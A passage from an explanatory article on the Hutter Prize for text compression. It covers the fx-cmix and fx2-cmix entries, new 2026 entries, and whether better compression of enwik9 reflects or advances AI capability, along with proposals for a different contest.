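With fx-cmix, Orav returned to the models themselves. He replaced a group of models from Rhatushnyak's paq8hp series, which earlier entries built on cmix had kept, with a group of his own. His page for fx-cmix says the program parses the structure of a Wikipedia article as it reads. It tracks whether the current position is inside a bracket, a quotation, a link, a list or a template, and which column of a table it has reached. Each of these facts can serve as a context. After a vertical bar in a table, for instance, the cell above may predict the next character better than the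 cell to the left. Orav also divided most of the contexts among 30 main predictors so that each context used memory more efficiently.

Orav and Knoll added some grammar in fx2-cmix. The program removes word endings, so that "compressing" and "compressed" can share statistics, and recognises types of word such as articles and conjunctions. It keeps four records of recent words. The first contains the undecoded dictionary codes, and the second contains every word of the current sentence. The third covers the paragraph but omits articles, conjunctions and some other types of word. The fourth also omits prepositions. In "the history and the geography of Estonia", the fourth record would hold only "history", "geography" and "Estonia". A model that uses it can learn that "Estonia" tends to follow "geography", whatever small words come between them. According to *fx2-cmix*, recognising the new word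 types produced large improvements.

These additions take time, and the program needed 65 hours to decompress enwik9 on a machine where the limit was 68. To save time, Orav and Knoll removed 13 predictors and three mixers from the cmix part and stopped updating a mixer's weights when its error was small. The final program still combines 461 models.

Orav and Knoll also used a language model, voyage-large-2-instruct, to produce a new article order. The model turned each article into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. A second program reduced each list to a single number, giving similar articles similar numbers, and they sorted the articles by that number. They then grouped neighbouring articles into clusters, restored the original order within each cluster and reversed the whole sequence. Finally, they moved special types of page, such as image pages, to the end by hand.

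The language model is not part of the entry, but the program's log and file sizes can be used to work out how much its help added to the entry's size. The archive contains 110,111,245 bytes of compressed text and 240,420 bytes of program and other data. The compressor is 441,463 bytes, which is 201,043 more than the program and other data in the archive. At the start of compression, the program unpacks a file of exactly 201,043 bytes into about 1.1 million bytes, almost certainly the list of articles in their new order. The archive doesn't need the list, presumably because the decompressor can restore the original order by sorting the articles by their identification numbers. If so, using a large model to decide which articles belong together added only 0.2% to the score.

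### New entries in 2026

At the end of April 2026, fx2-cmix still held the record on the prize page, 20 months after its entry date. By August there were at least two new entries. Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex builds on fx2-cmix, and cmix-obias builds on cmix-lex.

*cmix-obias* follows Kumar's approach of making the program faster and using the time saved to run better models. Fifteen optimisations make it 76% faster without skipping any weight updates, which leaves time for a recurrent network with 256 cells. The network uses the PPM model's forecast as a starting point for its own forecast. A much smaller network, with about 11,500 weights trained in advance, then corrects the forecasts. The build machine restored enwik9 exactly from the finished archive, but the project page doesn't give the total size or the result of the judging.

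Results from Mahoney's benchmark make it plausible, but not certain, that fx2-cmix has since lost the record. On 7 September 2026, He's tufazip took second place on that benchmark with a total about 5% smaller than that of fx2-cmix. By 21 November, according to Downing, a dozen hybrid compressors, which do not rely on a neural network alone, could beat tufazip's total. Any of them that also met the prize's limits would improve on the record by more than any enwik9 winner has so far.

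## Did the prize advance artificial intelligence?

The prize rests on the mathematical fact that predicting and compressing are the same task, and on two claims that need evidence. The first is that models which compress text better are also more capable at other things. Studies of language models support this, with restrictions that matter for the prize. The second is that the contest's entries have helped researchers build such models, but there is much less evidence for this.

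Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that one can also build a predictor with nearly the same error from any compressor that preserves order, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, so does its compressed form. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The restriction doesn't affect the prize's winners, because they all contain an explicit predictor.

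### Whether better compressors are more capable

The best-known evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024). The study measured how well about 30 public language models compressed web text, computer code and mathematical papers, and compared this with their average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95. The researchers used recent text to reduce the chance that the models had memorised it. They did not count the size of the models in the compressed size.

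A correlation this strong makes compression useful for comparing language models, but it does not show that working on compression is a good way to make them more capable, because a larger network trained on more text improves at both. Developers also improve models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and this training may not make them better at compressing ordinary text.

The prize also counts the size of the program, which changes the ranking. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Grégoire Delétang, Hutter and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. It compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, or about 83 million bytes, which is a quarter less than the prize record. But the weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so the total is about 140 times the size of the original file. The best total in the study came from a Transformer with 3.2 million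 weights, trained on enwik8, which reached 17.0% without its weights and 17.7% with them. This small network could not answer questions or write prose, as Chinchilla could. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage on enwik9 may have come from memorizing the text.

Later systems show the same trade-off with much smaller models. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines a language model of 135 million weights with predictors that learn during compression. It compresses enwik8 to about 11.7 million bytes (0.94 bits per character), 20% less than the 14.6 million bytes of cmix, but the weights take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the uncompressed file. Memory of Wikipedia probably does not explain the whole gain, because a document published after the model's training took only 0.72 bits per character, though this test used just one document.

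The length of the file also affects which program looks better. *ts_zip* uses a language model with 169 million weights trained in advance. Excluding program size, its output is 5% smaller than cmix's on enwik8 but 25% larger on enwik9. Its rate is about 1.1 bits per character on both files. Cmix starts with little more than a dictionary but keeps learning as it compresses, and its rate falls from 1.17 bits on the shorter file to 0.86 on the longer one. Its better result on enwik9 doesn't show that it understands English better than the language model does.

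The correlation that Huang and colleagues found does not carry over to prize scores, because they compared similar models on unfamiliar text and did not count the size of the weights, whereas the prize measures how much a small program can learn from one gigabyte, starting from almost nothing. Tommy He, who built tufazip because he found the compression view of intelligence appealing, still calls compression of one file "a limited measure of intelligence".

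### What the winning programs learn

Fraser, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, doubts that the contest rewards understanding. He argues that a model of meaning, such as one that follows the structure of a whole discussion, takes up more space than it saves. Winning programs often exploit the file's XML markup, its formatting and the conventions of English Wikipedia instead. He says nobody knows whether they are learning syntax, meaning or "just formatting".

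A new record requires a saving of about 1.1 million bytes, an average of 36 bits for each of the 243,426 pages in enwik9. The saving could come from better predictions of prose or of links, table cells and timestamps, and the recent winners have worked on both. A researcher should be able to measure how much each new entry saved from each source by adding up the code lengths for prose and markup separately.

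In the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter accepts that the top programs may be "somewhat tuned" to enwik9. This does not worry him because he estimates that the file holds enough knowledge that tuning a program to it means tuning it to exceed human performance. His reply is reasonable where the tuning involves facts or grammar, but it does not cover the fixed article orders in STARLIT and fx2-cmix, which are useless for any other text.

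One remedy would be to test the programs on text that entrants have not seen, as machine learning researchers usually do. Hutter considers this less reliable than charging for size:

- The unseen text may resemble the training text so closely that memorising one helps with the other.
- With enough entries, or if entrants adjust their programs after seeing their results, some programs will fit the test by accident.
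- An entrant may obtain the secret text and hide it in the program.
- If the test comes from a public source, a very large network may already have trained on it.

He suggests that some large networks may appear better than the prize records only for these reasons. Results on text written after a model's training make this unlikely as a general explanation, but he is right that such tests require more trust in the organisers. Anyone can check a prize entry by running it and comparing the output with enwik9.

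### Traces in AI research

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay published on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, concludes that twenty years of the contest have had "almost no visible influence on mainstream AI". The essay compares the winners to the demo scene, a subculture of programmers who compete to produce impressive effects from tiny programs. It suggests that the contest's most lasting contribution may be its test files, which other researchers use as a convenient baseline. Delétang, Tacconelli and He all used the files, but they did not need the programs that had won prizes for compressing them.

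The winners' methods have some documented links to AI research. Byron Knoll wrote his 2011 master's thesis on PAQ8, three years before he released cmix. According to Fraser's reading list, the thesis examined PAQ8 from a machine learning perspective and proposed new applications, and Knoll's supervisor was Nando de Freitas, a prominent machine learning researcher. Researchers at DeepMind, working with Hutter, later developed gated linear networks, which combine forecasts in much the same way as PAQ. But PAQ and its mixing formula are older than the prize. These cases show that data compression contributed something to machine learning, and the prize may have helped by keeping people interested in PAQ, but there is no evidence here that a winning entry led to a more capable AI system.

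Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, claimed that the winners had "predicted the next token" since 2006, many years before this became fashionable. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model predicts. The winners did predict text piece by piece, but so did PAQ before the prize and Shannon's human subjects in 1951. Being early also does not show that the winners were influential, and the developers of large language models did not need the prize to discover the idea.

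The clearest borrowing has been from artificial intelligence into compression. The recurrent network in cmix is a standard design from machine learning, and Orav and Knoll used a commercial language model to sort the articles for fx2-cmix.

### The size rule and large-scale training

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* attributes the prize's lack of influence mainly to the rule that makes cheating impossible, which counts every byte of the program toward the total size. AI has advanced through very large networks trained on enormous collections of text, while the prize uses a file of only one gigabyte. Suppose a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model achieves a smaller total only when the text exceeds 800 terabytes.

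The result for Chinchilla is similar. It saves about 27 MB more than fx2-cmix on a gigabyte of text, but its weights take up 140 GB. At that rate, it would have to compress about 5,000 gigabytes of text before the extra savings matched the size of its weights. The real figure would be higher, since fx2-cmix would also compress a longer text more efficiently.

Hutter's answer is online learning. He notes that very large Transformers trained this way have set records on enwik8 and enwik9 but are too slow for the prize. Another limitation is that the network can learn only from the file itself, whereas Chinchilla trained on more than a trillion tokens, several thousand times as much text as enwik9 contains. Hutter also suggests using a larger and more comprehensive text, which would reduce this difference, but contestants would need even longer to test each idea.

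### What the hardware limits exclude

Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks programs without the prize's hardware limits. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a Transformer by the French programmer Fabrice Bellard that learns as it compresses, with a total of 107,261,318 bytes. Cmix followed with 108,244,767, and fx2-cmix was third. Cmix needed 31 GB of memory and about a week to compress the file.

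Nncp gains more from a long text than cmix does. Its compressed data is 2% larger than cmix's on enwik8 but 1.2% smaller on enwik9. This reversal supports Hutter's decision to move to the larger file, enwik9.

In September, He's tufazip reached a total 1.7% smaller than nncp's. Tufazip's 4.33 MB of starting weights come from a network with 34 million weights, so each takes up about one bit. The program copies two trained layers from this network to fill the full network's twelve layers, and the copies then learn separately. The starting weights count toward the total, so they help only if they save more bytes than they take up.

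Tufazip was in second place when He submitted it, and the dozen hybrid compressors that Downing reported in November could all beat it. A hybrid combines a neural network with other kinds of predictor. *cmix-obias* is a hybrid, though it may not be one of the dozen. The success of the hybrids suggests that hand-designed predictors still capture regularities that a Transformer misses when it has only a gigabyte to learn from.

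Even with two GPUs running for a week, tufazip's total was only 4.5% smaller than fx2-cmix's, a gain equal to about three or four prize wins. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of the algorithm, because the programs differ in both. It does suggest that allowing GPUs would not by itself bring the contest close to modern AI. Chinchilla's compressed data was 25% smaller than the fx2-cmix archive, but Chinchilla relied on weights that both contests would count toward the total.

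In *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, Bowery (2023) defended Kumar's entry against the complaint that it was "mere" optimisation, and added to Hutter's reasons for excluding GPUs. He cited *The Hardware Lottery*, in which the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware, while good ideas that do not suit it look like failures. Kumar had made his program faster on a general-purpose processor, and Bowery thought this might help guide the design of future hardware.

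Hooker's argument is a good reason to want at least one contest that does not depend on GPUs. It is a weaker defence of the prize's own limits. Excluding GPUs keeps the contest affordable, but ordinary processors also favour some algorithms over others. They suit programs that look up statistics in large tables, as the winners do, and are poor at the long series of matrix multiplications in a Transformer. Nncp and tufazip would look like failures under the prize's rules, even though they compress the file better than fx2-cmix.

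### Proposals for a different contest

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes replacing the penalty for program size with a test on text written after the programs are submitted. Entrants could train on anything, including all of Wikipedia. The organisers would run each finished program on standard hardware, perhaps every month, and measure how well it predicted the changes people had since made to Wikipedia articles. Nobody could store the answers in advance, which deals with most of Hutter's objections to test sets. The program would also have to predict which articles will grow and which facts will go out of date.

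Every entrant would receive the current champion's forecasts as well. Suppose the champion gives the next bit a probability of 0.5, which takes one bit to encode. An entrant that gives it 0.8 needs only 0.32 bits and earns the difference, 0.68 bits. One that copies the champion earns nothing, however large its model, so entrants would have to find something the champion had missed.

This would bring the contest much closer to current research, but it would lose some of what Hutter values. The proposal limits the computing power for running a program but not for training it, so wealthy laboratories would have an advantage, though sharing the champion's forecasts might reduce it. Results would depend on what happened in a given month. An entrant could also edit Wikipedia to make its own predictions come true. The proposal includes a light filter for vandalism and edit wars, but sensible edits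 would pass.

OpenAI has since run a contest, Parameter Golf, that combined a strict size limit with modern hardware. Entrants had ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a language model, and the training code and weights together could take up at most 16 MB. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026, *Parameter Golf*). According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, helped by $1 million of computing time from a sponsor.

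Some of them used methods familiar to prize entrants. One program scored each piece of text before learning from it, as a compressor that learns online does. Another replaced capital letters with special tokens that let it restore the original text exactly. OpenAI does not mention the Hutter Prize, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. But the response suggests that a tight size limit need not put AI researchers off. They could test an idea in ten minutes with their usual tools, whereas a full run of a prize entry takes two or three days to compress the text and as long again to decompress it.
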